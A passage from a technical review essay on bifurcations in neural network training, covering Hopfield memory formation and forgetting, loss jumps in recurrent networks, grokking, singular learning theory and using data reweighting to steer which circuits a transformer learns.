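### Planted bifurcations

Hazelden and Shea-Brown tested their theorem on 32-neuron tanh networks, each with one known bifurcation. To build each network, they combined a block of one or two variables at the critical multiplier with a random, safely stable block for the others. They then applied a random rotation to spread the critical pattern across every neuron, and added weak random connections to couple it to the stable block. This coupling moves the threshold, so they located it numerically.

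Each network has 1,024 connection weights and 32 biases. Hazelden and Shea-Brown ran each network from two starting states for 1,024 steps and kept the last six steps of each run. They then computed the Jacobian, which describes how each of the 384 activations in those steps depends on each of the 1,056 parameters. They repeated this at 14 distances from the threshold, from 0.1 down to 0.0002 in μ, with five random seeds for each type of bifurcation. They made the prediction from the critical eigenvectors and the motion along them, without fitting it to the measured Jacobian.

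The effective rank of a matrix is roughly the number of directions that account for most of its size. Hazelden and Shea-Brown calculated it for the Jacobian times its transpose. The averages at the closest distance were as follows.

| Bifurcation | Predicted rank | Effective rank | Error in the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitchfork | 1 | 1.04 | 0.7% |
| Transcritical | 1 | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| Saddle-node | 1 | 1.01 | 3.3% |
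| Flip | 1 | 1.07 | 8.4% |
| Neimark–Sacker | 2 | 2.08 | 7.5% |

One channel, or two in the oscillatory case, therefore reproduces a matrix of about 400,000 numbers fairly accurately. The set-up favours the approximation, because by the last six steps effects along the critical pattern have built up over a thousand steps, while effects in the other directions levelled off long before.

Low rank can have another cause in the Neimark–Sacker networks. Past the threshold, their state circulates around a closed loop. A small change in the weights alters how fast it circulates, so the state drifts further and further from where it would have been. This sensitivity can dominate the Jacobian well away from the bifurcation, so the effective rank need not fall steadily as a network approaches the threshold.

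Planting the bifurcation guarantees that it is isolated and of a known type. The experiment shows that the approximation is accurate when such a bifurcation occurs, but not how often training leads a network to one. Hazelden and Shea-Brown say they do not claim that random networks behave this cleanly.

### Creating and destroying memories

In *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, Essex and colleagues looked for bifurcations in a network that learns. A Hopfield network stores patterns as stable fixed points and recalls one by settling into it from a nearby state. Theirs has 81 neurons with symmetric connections, which makes 3,240 distinct weights. Without input it follows

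x_i′ = −x_i + g Σ_j F(ω_ij)F(x_j),

where ω_ij is a weight, F is an S-shaped function and g is 0.3. Training is Hebbian: each weight drifts towards the product of its two neurons' outputs. The network saw six random patterns of +1s and −1s in rotation, each for 12 time units, over 6,000 time units in all.

Essex and colleagues used the training time t as their single control parameter. They froze the weights at their values at time t, removed the input and looked for the fixed points.

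At first the silent state is the only attractor. At t = 6.5 it loses stability in a pitchfork bifurcation, and two new attractors appear. The eigenvalue condition from the previous section explains the timing. F has slope 1.4 at zero, so the silent state becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix F(ω_ij) reaches 1/(0.3 × 1.4) = 2.38. Training on the first pattern, s, pushes ω_ij towards roughly s_i s_j. Once every F(ω_ij) has size w and the same sign as s_i s_j, the largest eigenvalue is 80w, so w needs to reach only 0.03, which takes about 6.6 time units at this learning rate.

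The same calculation gives the critical direction. Its entry for the connection between neurons i and j is proportional to s_i s_j, so all 3,240 weights have equal influence on the threshold. Hebbian learning moves the weights directly along this direction. A single combination of all the weights therefore controls the bifurcation, rather than any small group of them. Essex and colleagues remark that no weight is more significant than the others for learning, which is almost literally true at this first bifurcation.

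After that, saddle-node bifurcations create most of the new attractors. One pair at t = 22.88 brings the number of attractors to four, and two more pairs near t = 35.9 bring it to eight. They come in pairs because the equations are symmetric under reversing the sign of every activation, so each attractor has a mirror image. Showing the network one pattern creates several attractors at once, which is a likely source of spurious memories (attractors that match none of the training patterns).

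Saddle-node bifurcations also destroy memories. Between t = 508.9 and t = 509.0, two attractors merged with unstable fixed points and vanished. The fifth pattern had its own attractor at t = 500, but by t = 2,000 the network, when started from that pattern, settled into an attractor shared with three other patterns. At the end of training, four patterns had their own attractors and two shared one. When the network was trained on a different set of six random patterns with the same statistics, each pattern got its own attractor.

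Essex and colleagues then switched the trained network to a new set of patterns. Within 65 time units, a saddle-node bifurcation had removed one of the old memories and its mirror image. Machine-learning researchers call this sudden loss of an earlier task catastrophic forgetting, and here the bifurcation that causes it can be seen directly.

A bifurcation diagram against t shows when a memory vanishes. Showing where the weights crossed a bifurcation surface is harder, and Essex and colleagues could do it completely only for a network of three neurons and three weights. The pitchfork is the only bifurcation in that network. They traced its surface numerically, but with their settings it also has an exact equation. If a, b and c are the three values F(ω_ij), the silent state loses stability on the part of

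a² + b² + c² + 14abc = 1/49

that encloses the origin. During training the weights left this region at about t = 48, re-entered it at about t = 52 and left for good at about t = 79. Two attractors therefore appeared, vanished and reappeared in different places. (The network never had more than two, so it could not learn its three patterns.)

A complete map is infeasible with 3,240 weights, so Essex and colleagues computed one slice. They fixed 3,237 weights at their t = 22.88 values, varied the other three, and confirmed that the path of the weights meets the saddle-node surface at that time. The slice is valid only at that time because its shape changes as the fixed weights change during training. They also argue that forgetting during training on a single task happens when the weights recross the surface that created the memory. They infer this from the zigzag path of the weights and the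 apparent closeness of the surfaces, but proving it would require a series of slices. The disappearance of attractors at saddle-nodes does not depend on that inference.

An engineer would not need the map, because finding the critical direction at a fold, by the method in the previous section, is a small calculation for 81 neurons. Essex and colleagues did not do this calculation, so their results show when forgetting occurs but not which combination of weights causes it.

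### Jumps in the loss

Most networks learn by gradient descent instead, and there a bifurcation can disrupt the learning itself. Kenji Doya pointed this out in 1992 for a network with a single neuron. Later studies disagreed about whether bifurcations coincide with jumps in performance, until Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, proved a connection for piecewise-linear networks. These follow

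z_t = A z_{t−1} + W max(z_{t−1}, 0) + h,

where A is a diagonal matrix. As long as no activation changes sign, the equation is linear.

A single neuron shows why gradients can explode. Suppose that when its current value z is positive, its next value is wz + 1. The fixed point is 1/(1 − w), which is 10 at w = 0.9 and 100 at w = 0.99. Its derivative with respect to w is 1/(1 − w)², which rises from 100 to 10,000. Both go to infinity as w approaches 1. Eisenmann and colleagues call this a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, and they prove that it sends the gradient of the loss to infinity for every starting state that leads to the fixed point. They also prove that the gradient goes to zero at a border collision, where a fixed point or cycle vanishes or changes its behaviour on reaching the boundary at which a neuron switches on or off.

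They wrote an algorithm called SCYFI to find such events in larger networks. A network of M neurons has 2^M possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, so a cycle of k steps allows about 2^(Mk) combinations, or about a trillion for ten neurons and four steps. SCYFI picks a combination, solves the resulting linear equations, and checks whether the signs of the solution match that combination. If they don't, it tries the combination given by the solution's signs, and it restarts at random when it gets stuck. In networks of two neurons, the number of combinations it tried before finding a cycle grew roughly in proportion to the cycle's length, but there is no general guarantee of this speed.

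Eisenmann and colleagues first trained two parameters of a small network to reproduce a 16-step cycle. The cliffs in the loss lined up with the bifurcation curves, and in both training runs they plotted, the loss jumped as the parameters crossed a curve. They then trained a network with 272 parameters on voltage recordings from a rodent brain cell. Its loss had several steep jumps, and SCYFI traced one of them to a degenerate transcritical bifurcation. The network was producing realistic spikes just before the bifurcation, but at the bifurcation its activations diverged towards minus infinity.

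That is good evidence that bifurcations cause some loss jumps in trained networks, but not that they cause most of them. This particular bifurcation also cannot occur in a tanh network, whose activations stay between −1 and 1.

Generalised teacher forcing can prevent the degenerate transcritical bifurcation during training. At each training step, it replaces a share α of the network's state with a state inferred from the data, which multiplies the influence of past states by 1 − α. If the sizes of A and W add up to r, and r is greater than 1, any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 rules out the bifurcation. For r = 1.25, that range is 0.2 to 1. In an example with ten neurons, an α of 0.1 was enough to turn a loss curve with several sharp jumps into a smooth one.

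*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) extends the SCYFI algorithm. It takes the fixed points that SCYFI finds, moves the state slightly along their eigenvectors, and follows the dynamics forwards or backwards. Following them backwards traces a saddle's stable manifold, the set of states that flow into the saddle. Essex and colleagues found that such manifolds form the borders between memories and so determine which memory a given input retrieves.

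In *Ghost mechanism*, Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) explain a different kind of jump, the sudden improvement after a long plateau. Just after a saddle-node has removed its fixed points, the state still slows down where they used to be. Dinc and colleagues reduce this slow passage to x′ = r + x², in which a state that starts at zero takes a time of about π/(2√r) to escape. A network can use this delay as a timer. Waiting 100 time units before responding requires an r of about 0.00025. A training step that lowers r by 0.0003 brings the fixed points back, and the state never escapes. The gradient can then vanish, leaving the network stuck with a confident wrong answer.

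The largest safe learning rate therefore falls as a power of the delay to be learned. Dinc and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in recurrent networks with weight matrices of rank one and two, and found the same difficulties in full-rank networks on memory tasks. In the low-rank networks, the slow region formed before the loss dropped. A jump in performance can therefore result from a nearby bifurcation without happening when the weights cross it.

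### Interference between subtasks

Hazelden and Shea-Brown's theory also predicts which subtasks gain and which lose. To test this, they trained one network to produce two kinds of motion. It had to settle at one of two fixed points from some starting states and approach a steady oscillation from others. It used the same two outputs for both.

The network learned the fixed points abruptly, near step 8,800. As the loss for the fixed points fell, the loss for the oscillation rose and stayed high long afterwards. The network eventually learned both, so lack of capacity does not explain the delay. The effective rank collapsed around the first drop in loss and remained low for much of the later training, which is consistent with both error signals passing through one narrow channel.

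Hazelden and Shea-Brown then compared predicted and observed changes in each loss at the main events. Most predictions were close to the observed changes, and the predicted signs were generally right, though they give no hit rate. A few predictions were far off, which they attribute to directions that the approximation leaves out. Relying on the prediction would require knowing in advance when those directions matter. Hazelden and Shea-Brown recommend measuring the rank and amplification during training, and warn against assuming that every loss jump is an isolated bifurcation.

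They also tried to remove the interference. At each update, their correction finds the directions in weight space to which the activations respond most strongly and shrinks the gradient step along them, roughly in proportion to the squared response. It leaves the step along all other directions unchanged. The large swings in the loss remained when they corrected one direction, but when they corrected three, the loss fell smoothly throughout the period they compared.

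The failure is informative because, on the simplest reading of the theory, correcting one direction should be enough. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges along any direction in which the step size times the curvature exceeds 2. Suppose the step size is 0.01 and the three largest curvatures are 1,000, 600 and 400. Correcting only the first direction leaves the other two unstable. Three directions would also be expected if a fixed-point bifurcation, which has one critical direction, occurred together with the onset of an oscillation, which has two. Hazelden and Shea-Brown did not check whether the three corrected directions were these critical directions, and they treat the result only as supporting evidence.

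Their largest example is a network trained on 15 cognitive tasks, several of which require it to remember a stimulus. One of its inputs takes one value during the memory period and another during the response period. They varied this input gradually between the two values and measured how sensitive the activations were to the weights. All 15 tasks showed bands of amplification.

For one task, MemoryPro, they located the fixed points independently. The network had a ring of stable fixed points in the memory period, each storing a different stimulus, and a single stable fixed point in the response period. Amplification was strongest in the same range of input values where the network switched between these two arrangements. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only one of 15 tasks, and the control parameter was an input. Movement along a ring of fixed points is also slow even when no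 bifurcation is near, because nothing pushes the state back along the ring. Strong amplification in the other 14 tasks could come from similarly slow movement rather than from a bifurcation.

### Moving the weights deliberately

The most direct test would be to take a trained recurrent network, compute its critical direction, move the weights along it and check whether the behaviour changes at the predicted distance. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

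The test need not take much computation. In a network with 1,056 parameters, like the planted ones, a step in a random direction typically shifts μ by only about 3% as much as a step of the same length in the critical direction. Near the threshold, random steps should therefore need to be about thirty times longer to produce the same change, and steps along the bifurcation surface should produce almost none. If random steps worked nearly as well, the critical direction would have little practical use.

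Several experiments come close. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) strengthened or weakened one component of the recurrent weights at a time and reran the network. The components came from a singular value decomposition, which ranks patterns by how much the weight matrix amplifies them in one step, whereas the critical direction depends on what persists over many steps. The two can still overlap considerably. In the two-neuron example of the previous section, the largest singular component is 33° from the critical direction, and a step along it changes the eigenvalue 84% as much as an equal step along the critical direction. A successful intervention on a singular component would therefore not show that bifurcation theory was needed to find that component.

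*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes an intervention on the activations of a network that moved between two clusters of states. Silencing a small group of neurons stopped the switching and removed the critical pairs of eigenvalues. Silencing neurons outside the switching circuit did not stop the switching. This links particular neurons to a change in the dynamics, but the researchers chose them by analysing the circuit and changed no weights.

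In *Recurrent neural chemical reaction networks trained to switch dynamical behaviours*, Dack, Plesa and Ouldridge (2026) simulated a chemical system that works like a recurrent network, with reaction rates as its weights, and trained it to sit exactly at a Hopf bifurcation. They then randomly changed 30 of its parameters by up to 10%. Some of the altered networks oscillated and others settled to rest, although the training data had included neither behaviour. Both outcomes are expected so close to a bifurcation surface. Dack and colleagues did not predict which changes would produce which behaviour.

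The strictest forecasts come from a language model that takes its own averaged output as its next input. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones used the saddle-node normal form to predict how long the model would stay near a cycle that had just vanished, and fixed every forecast before running the test. Of 48 predictions, 42 were correct to within one pass around the cycle. Jones varied two parameters, the sampling temperature and the strength of a vector added to the activations, and left the weights unchanged.

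## The view that weights are the state and training conditions the controls

The second position treats a network's weights as the state and training conditions, such as the data, the weight penalty and the architecture, as the controls. It centres on the possibility that if an engineer moved the weights along the critical direction while training continued, gradient descent could move them straight back.

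A network with two weights shows the difference. It multiplies its input x by w₁ and the result by w₂, and trains to predict a target y. Suppose x and y average zero, x has variance 1, and s is the covariance of x and y. With a penalty of strength α on large weights, the loss is, up to a constant,

L = ½(w₁w₂ − s)² + ½α(w₁² + w₂²).

The gradient is zero when both weights are zero. The Hessian there has the eigenvalue α − s in the direction (1, 1) and α + s in the direction (1, −1). When s rises past α, zero becomes unstable in the direction (1, 1) and the weights move to w₁ = w₂ = ±√(s − α). This is a supercritical pitchfork bifurcation with μ = s − α.

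When α = 0.3 and s = 0.2, the Hessian correctly shows that (1, 1) is the direction closest to instability. If the engineer pushes both weights to 0.5, along that direction, gradient descent returns them to zero. Raising s to 0.34 makes them settle at 0.2 or −0.2, and so does lowering α to 0.16 while keeping s at 0.2. So s and α determine whether the weights settle away from zero along the direction the Hessian identifies.

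Once training has stopped, a change an engineer makes to the weights persists, so the weights are controls again. The second position therefore concerns changes that happen during training, including later fine-tuning.

This view also has a practical attraction, because it can keep the number of controls small. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* notes that the usual methods of bifurcation analysis work well when there are relatively few controls, about as many as there are state variables. If the neurons are the state and the weights are the controls, there are far more controls than state variables. A training run has only a handful of numerical settings, although its data can vary in countless ways.

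### Reducing the loss to one unknown

In the two-weight network, the direction (1, −1) could be ignored. Usually, though, moving the weights along the unstable direction also shifts them slightly in other directions, and Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction accounts for this shift. The method is related to centre-manifold reduction, but it finds only the resting points near a bifurcation, not the motion towards them.

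When the Hessian at a critical point has one zero eigenvalue, with eigenvector v₀, finding the critical points nearby reduces to solving one equation in one unknown, however many weights the network has. Any nearby setting of the weights is the original critical point plus a distance a along v₀ and a displacement w at right angles to v₀. For this setting to be a critical point too, the slope of the loss must be zero in every direction. The Hessian has no zero eigenvalue among the directions at right angles to v₀, so for each small a and each nearby value of the control μ, the implicit function theorem gives exactly one small w that makes the slope zero in those directions. Substituting this w into the remaining condition, that the slope along v₀ is zero, gives the equation g(a, μ) = 0, with a as the unknown.

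The substitution can change the answer. Suppose the loss is

L = ½μa² + ½b² − a²b + ¼a⁴.

The slope in b is zero at b = a², and substituting this value gives ½μa² − ¼a⁴. Ignoring b by setting it to zero would instead give ½μa² + ¼a⁴. The sign of the a⁴ term determines whether new minima appear gradually or the weights have to jump.

In *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, Michael Alexander applies the reduction to networks with one hidden layer. The control is a dial λ that changes the hidden neurons from linear to non-linear. A neuron with total input z produces (1 − λ)z + λ tanh z, so at λ = 0 the network is linear and at λ = 1 it is an ordinary tanh network. Alexander assumes that a resting point persists as λ varies, which rules out a fold. With μ as the distance of λ from its critical value, the reduced equation is approximately

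a(cμ + ½g₂a + ⅙g₃a²) = 0.

If g₂ is not zero, the bifurcation is transcritical. If the loss is symmetric under reversing a, g₂ must be zero and the bifurcation is a pitchfork. The tanh function is antisymmetric, which makes g₂ small but not zero. For a network with five inputs and ten hidden neurons, Alexander calculates g₂ = −0.0028 and g₃ = 0.622, so the bifurcation is close to a pitchfork.

That network has 50 trainable weights. At λ = 0 its output depends on only five combinations of them, and the curvature in the other 45 directions is 0.004, all of it from the weight penalty. Alexander followed the minimum as λ rose and computed the full Hessian at 401 values of λ. The smallest curvature reached zero at λ = 0.721, in a single direction. The loss changed smoothly through this point, so monitoring the loss alone would not have detected it.

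The numerical crossing is convincing, but two of the formulas around it are not. The formula for g₃ differentiates the loss along the straight line v₀, so it omits the response of the other directions, like b in the example above. That response can only lower g₃. The correction involves dividing by the other curvatures, the smallest of which was only 0.0006, so it may well be large enough to make g₃ negative and the pitchfork subcritical. The other formula predicts a threshold of 0.713, which is close. However, it derives the falling curvature from a part of the Hessian that is never negative and neglects the part that comes from the network's remaining errors. The penalty adds 0.004 to the curvature, so only the errors could have brought the total down to zero.

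No ordinary training run varies Alexander's λ, because the activation function stays the same throughout. Engineers do choose the width and the weight penalty, and both affect where the threshold lies. With the penalty at 0.004, the crossing came at λ = 0.37 for three hidden neurons and 0.99 for fifteen, and there was none for twenty or more. Engineers can change the width between runs but not during one.

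### Settings that act as controls

The learning rate is a control in every training run. Along a direction with curvature κ, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηκ. At ηκ = 2 this multiplier reaches −1, which is the flip bifurcation, and the weights begin to bounce from side to side. Large networks often train with their highest curvature near this limit and still improve. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains how they can converge by separating the motion along the set of minima from the bouncing across it. The explanation depends on the sign of one coefficient in the normal form. Practical models appear to have the favourable sign, but nobody has derived this from first principles, and it is unclear why training drives the curvature up to the limit.

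The amount of data can also act as a control. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that must learn both easy and hard features of the input. Gradient descent learns the easy features within a few steps and arrives at a saddle. If the sample is larger than a critical size, the Hessian there has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points partly towards the hard features. No eigenvector points even partly towards them if the sample is smaller. An engineer with too little data could not find the useful direction by examining the weights more carefully, because the loss surface does not yet contain it. The critical size depends on the loss function, learning rate, starting weights and activation function, so these can be adjusted too.

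The cusp in Kiselev's router model also has training conditions as its controls, and it comes from an explicit update rule. In the limit of small steps, reinforcement of strength a and decay at rate γ give expert i's score r_i the equation

r_i′ = a p_i − γr_i + b_i.

Here p_i is the probability of choosing expert i, and b_i reflects any built-in advantage. With two experts, the standard softmax rule gives p₁ − p₂ = tanh(y/2T), where y is the difference in scores. Subtracting one expert's equation from the other's then gives the router equation from the first section, with h = b₁ − b₂. At the cusp point, the first and second derivatives with respect to y are zero and the third is −γ/(2T²). The cubic form follows from the softmax, so Kiselev did not have to assume it.

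The equation also predicts the effect of the load-balancing term that developers usually add to counteract whichever expert is getting more inputs. A term of strength ρ replaces a with a − ρ. With a = 4 and γ = T = 1, the two jumps of the hysteresis loop are 2.13 apart in h. Setting ρ to 1 narrows the loop to 0.83, and setting it to 2 removes it. In Kiselev's simulations of the update rule, the loop shrank as ρ grew and was small near the value at which the equation predicts it will disappear.

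Kiselev also trained small models that send each input to only one of two experts. A weak balancing penalty barely reduced the imbalance, while a stronger one restored the use of both experts and, with it, accuracy in recognising handwritten digits. This is roughly what the theory predicts. Such models can also reach a state in which one expert receives no inputs and is practically impossible to bring back into use, which an ordinary fold does not describe.

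### A bifurcation in a probe

Most networks do not come with an equation like Kiselev's. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, attaches a simple statistical model, or probe, to a network and looks for a bifurcation in the probe. The probe has K movable points, called prototypes, and describes the activations z of one layer as K round clusters centred on them. It also learns a precision β, which sets how tight the clusters are. The probe does not affect the network's training.

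When all the prototypes sit together at the average activation, the slope of the probe's loss is zero. For moving them apart along a direction in which the activations have variance σ², the curvature is

(β/K)(1 − βσ²).

As β rises, this reaches zero first in the direction of largest variance, at the critical precision

β_c = 1/λ_max(Cov z),

where λ_max(Cov z) is the largest eigenvalue of the activations' covariance matrix. If that eigenvalue is 4, the prototypes separate when β passes 0.25. (This is the threshold of the modern Hopfield networks in an earlier section, written with a covariance matrix.) Yang derives a supercritical pitchfork for the separation.

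The pitchfork is a bifurcation of the prototypes, not of the network's weights. The weights affect it only through the covariance of the activations, which sets the threshold. Crossing the threshold therefore implies that the activations have spread out enough for the probe to separate them into groups. The network's training dynamics may or may not have a bifurcation at that time.

Yang's most striking result concerns sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. Yang trained one with 2,048 features for 20,000 steps on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. To score a feature, Yang took the 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that activated it most and calculated its purity, the share of those tokens with the most common part of speech among them.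 For 100 random tokens, this share would be about 0.22.

Yang ranked the features by purity after 1,000 steps, 5% of the way through training. By the end, the top tenth of that ranking had an average purity of 0.82, against 0.47 for the bottom tenth. Yang calls this a feature lottery, because the features seem to acquire their roles when the symmetric state loses stability. That timing is consistent with the rank correlation between features' current and final purity, which was 0.03 at step 46, 0.16 at step 261, which Yang identifies as the onset, and 0.41 at step 1,000.

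However, a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the final ranks, so much of the outcome is still undetermined at the 5% mark. The correlation reached 0.88 by step 10,000. The theory also predicts only that the correlation is positive, which would be true of features that formed gradually too. The sharp rise around the onset is better evidence, although Yang derived the pitchfork for a different loss from the autoencoder's.

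The grokking experiments separate the crossing from the visible change. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only later generalises. Yang trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97, with three runs at each strength of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

| Weight decay | Step at which β passes β_c | Step at which the network generalises |
|---|---|---|
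| 1.0 | 37 | 8,900 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 38,150 |
| 0 | 36 | not within 50,000 |

In Yang's interpretation, the network becomes able to generalise within about 40 steps, then stays near a saddle for thousands of steps until weight decay moves it away. But the crossing happened at the same time in runs that never generalised, so by itself it does not predict whether or when a network will grok. The normal form does not explain the delay either, because in it the symmetric state breaks up faster the further β is above β_c, yet the runs without weight decay ended with the highest ratio.

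Weight decay, a training condition, did control the outcome. With a decay of 0.1 and a longer run, the network generalised after about 147,000 steps. This result supports the second position's choice of controls more than it supports the pitchfork.

The ratio β/β_c may still be useful for monitoring. Yang altered the training of an image model in two ways, one that made the model worse and one that made it better. Both times, the ratio departed from its normal course at epoch 2, about eight epochs before the clustering accuracy did. Each result comes from a single run, with detection thresholds that Yang chose afterwards. Applied directly to Pythia's activations, the probe starts above its threshold, so there is no crossing to observe.

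### How more data changes the preferred solution

Singular learning theory gives the amount of data a precise role as a control. Sumio Watanabe developed it for models, including neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same function. It describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting rather than selecting one. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, gives each setting a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is the setting's average loss on them.

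The free energy of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of its total weight in the posterior, apart from a constant shared by all regions, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For large n it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c,

where L is now the lowest loss in the region and c is roughly constant. The number λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. (It has nothing to do with Alexander's dial.) Consider the volume of weight settings whose loss is within some tolerance of the lowest. Each time the tolerance halves, this volume shrinks by a factor of about 2^λ. In a model where every weight matters separately, λ is half the number of weights, and redundancy among the weights lowers it.

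When data are scarce, a region with a higher loss but a lower λ can be more probable. As n grows, nL outgrows λ log n, and the posterior moves to a region with lower loss and higher λ. The move is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) were able to check this in detail in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. The toy model compresses six input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. It assigns each feature an arrow in the plane, and the best arrangements are regular polygons. A pentagon represents five features and ignores the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

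| Arrangement | Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The hexagon has to fix three more numbers, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and a bias, and each adds one half to λ. Setting the two free energies equal gives

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + (difference in c).

Without the constants, the predicted switch would come at about n = 445. Including them moves it to about 600, which is where the hexagon overtook the pentagon when Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at various values of n.

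The same model also changes suddenly during ordinary training. The loss stays level for a while, then drops as the arrows rearrange, for example from a square to a pentagon. The plateaus correspond to the same family of polygons, and the estimated λ rises at each drop.

These two kinds of transition are easy to confuse. In the Bayesian one, the whole probability distribution shifts as n changes, and the shift has no trajectory or defined duration. In the training run, the data distribution and the loss surface stay fixed while the weights move from one critical point towards another. Since no control changes, the drop in loss need not involve a bifurcation.

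The Bayesian switch is also not a bifurcation in the sense of the earlier sections. In the cusp potential with μ = 3, the two valleys are equally deep at ε = 0, but neither disappears until ε reaches 2 or −2. A system that always occupies the deeper valley switches at ε = 0, with no hysteresis. The posterior behaves like this, except that it also depends on the valley's width. Gradient descent behaves more like a system that only moves downhill, which stays in its valley until the valley disappears. The posterior can switch without any eigenvalue of the Hessian reaching zero, so there may be no critical direction to find.

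Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every sudden change in training has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two arrangements. Falling loss and rising λ fit this hypothesis, but they are only a modest test of it, because many accounts of learning predict that better solutions are more complex. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which reports similar stages in reinforcement learning, describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and its link to the stages of gradient-based training as conjectural.

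The theory also offers an account of grokking. A solution that memorises and one that generalises can have nearly the same training loss. The difference in λ then determines which is preferred. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) takes this approach and derives exact learning coefficients for a class of shallow networks. When the losses are equal, the gap in free energy grows like log n, so more data favours the region with the smaller λ. This predicts which solution is preferred at a given n, but not how many training steps the model takes to reach it.

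### Testing a formula for the waiting time

Under the Arrhenius law in chemistry, the time a reaction takes grows exponentially with the energy barrier the molecules must cross. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether a similar relationship holds for neural networks, with free energy in place of energy.

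Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. For these, the logarithm of the delay between memorising and generalising was related to the change in free energy. The slope was as Lakkapragada expected, but the relation explained little of the variation. The analysis also leaves out the 332 networks that did not grok. These presumably include the slowest ones, so the fit may not represent the full range of delays.

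In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the slope had the opposite sign. It changed sign when Lakkapragada used a different method to detect the transitions, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

A more basic difficulty is that the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, whereas these experiments measured the difference between the start and the end. The barrier can be high even when that difference is small, just as a ball can need a large push to leave one valley for another that is only slightly deeper. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating free-energy barriers as future work, so the law remains untested.

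Yang's grokking runs do not favour such a law either. Across six strengths of weight decay, the delay was roughly proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23, which fitted much better than an exponential formula of the barrier-crossing type. Under this fit, halving the weight decay multiplies the delay by about 2.3. An engineer could use a rule of this kind, but so far it applies to one small task.

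### Changing the data to change the circuit

If the data are a control, we should be able to calculate which change in the data will produce a desired change in the network. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the measurement this requires. Suppose a small fraction h of the training data is replaced by data of another kind, such as computer code. For one component of the network, such as an attention head, let φ be the increase in loss when that component's weights vary and the others stay fixed. φ is averaged over weight settings close to the trained ones, in proportion to their Bayesian probability. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which this average changes with h, up to a scale factor.

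Measuring χ does not require any training on the new data, because

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. Baker and colleagues sample nearby weight settings by adding noise to gradient descent, and calculate how φ and ΔL vary together.

A single weight with loss ½kw² shows why random variation at fixed data predicts the response to different data. Under Bayesian sampling, the weight's variance is proportional to 1/k. If a change in the data applies a small force f to the weight, its average shifts by f/k, so both the variance and the shift are large when the curvature k is small. The method is therefore least reliable near a bifurcation, where k approaches zero and even a small change in the data may be too large for a linear estimate.

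Baker and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with two layers, 16 attention heads and 3 million parameters. For a large sample of tokens in context, they estimated how each head would respond if that combination of token and context became more frequent, then looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. The second-largest pattern separated the induction circuit, a set of cooperating heads that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text, from the other heads. In each layer, the second-largest pattern accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

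Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation in reverse. To first order, a small change dh in the data changes the network's averages by

dμ = χ dh,

where χ is now the whole table and μ is the list of averages, one per component. For a desired change dμ, the smallest change in the data is dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. "Smallest" again depends on how one measures distance, this time between datasets. Some targets are unreachable, because no reweighting of the available data affects them.

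For the induction circuit, the calculation identifies a set of tokens to emphasise or ignore. These are mostly in repeated sequences, such as the second appearance of a rare biological term. Wang and Murfet multiplied the weight of these tokens in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models at each setting. At 0, induction heads hardly formed. At 2 and 4, they formed earlier and more strongly than in the unmodified runs. The unmodified models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained at 4 often had three.

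This is the closest thing either position has to a working control over an abrupt change in a language model, and the control is a property of the data. The theory's contribution is less clear. The induction circuit is useful specifically on repeated sequences, so a simple search for repeated pairs of words would have found many of the same tokens.

In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data contained no incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so checking the nesting and comparing the two counts both fit the data perfectly. The two rules differ only on the excluded strings, where checking the nesting gives an accuracy near 1 and counting gives one near 0. The 100 models trained on the original data had an average accuracy of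 0.310 on these strings.

Both rules have zero training loss, so the theory predicts that training will favour the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet calculated which training strings raise λ more for one rule than for the other, and made additional strings of each type. As predicted, strings that were nearly nested made the nesting rule more complex. All 100 models trained with them learned to count, and the average accuracy fell to 0.004. Both rules classify all the added strings identically, so the strings don't directly show which rule is right.

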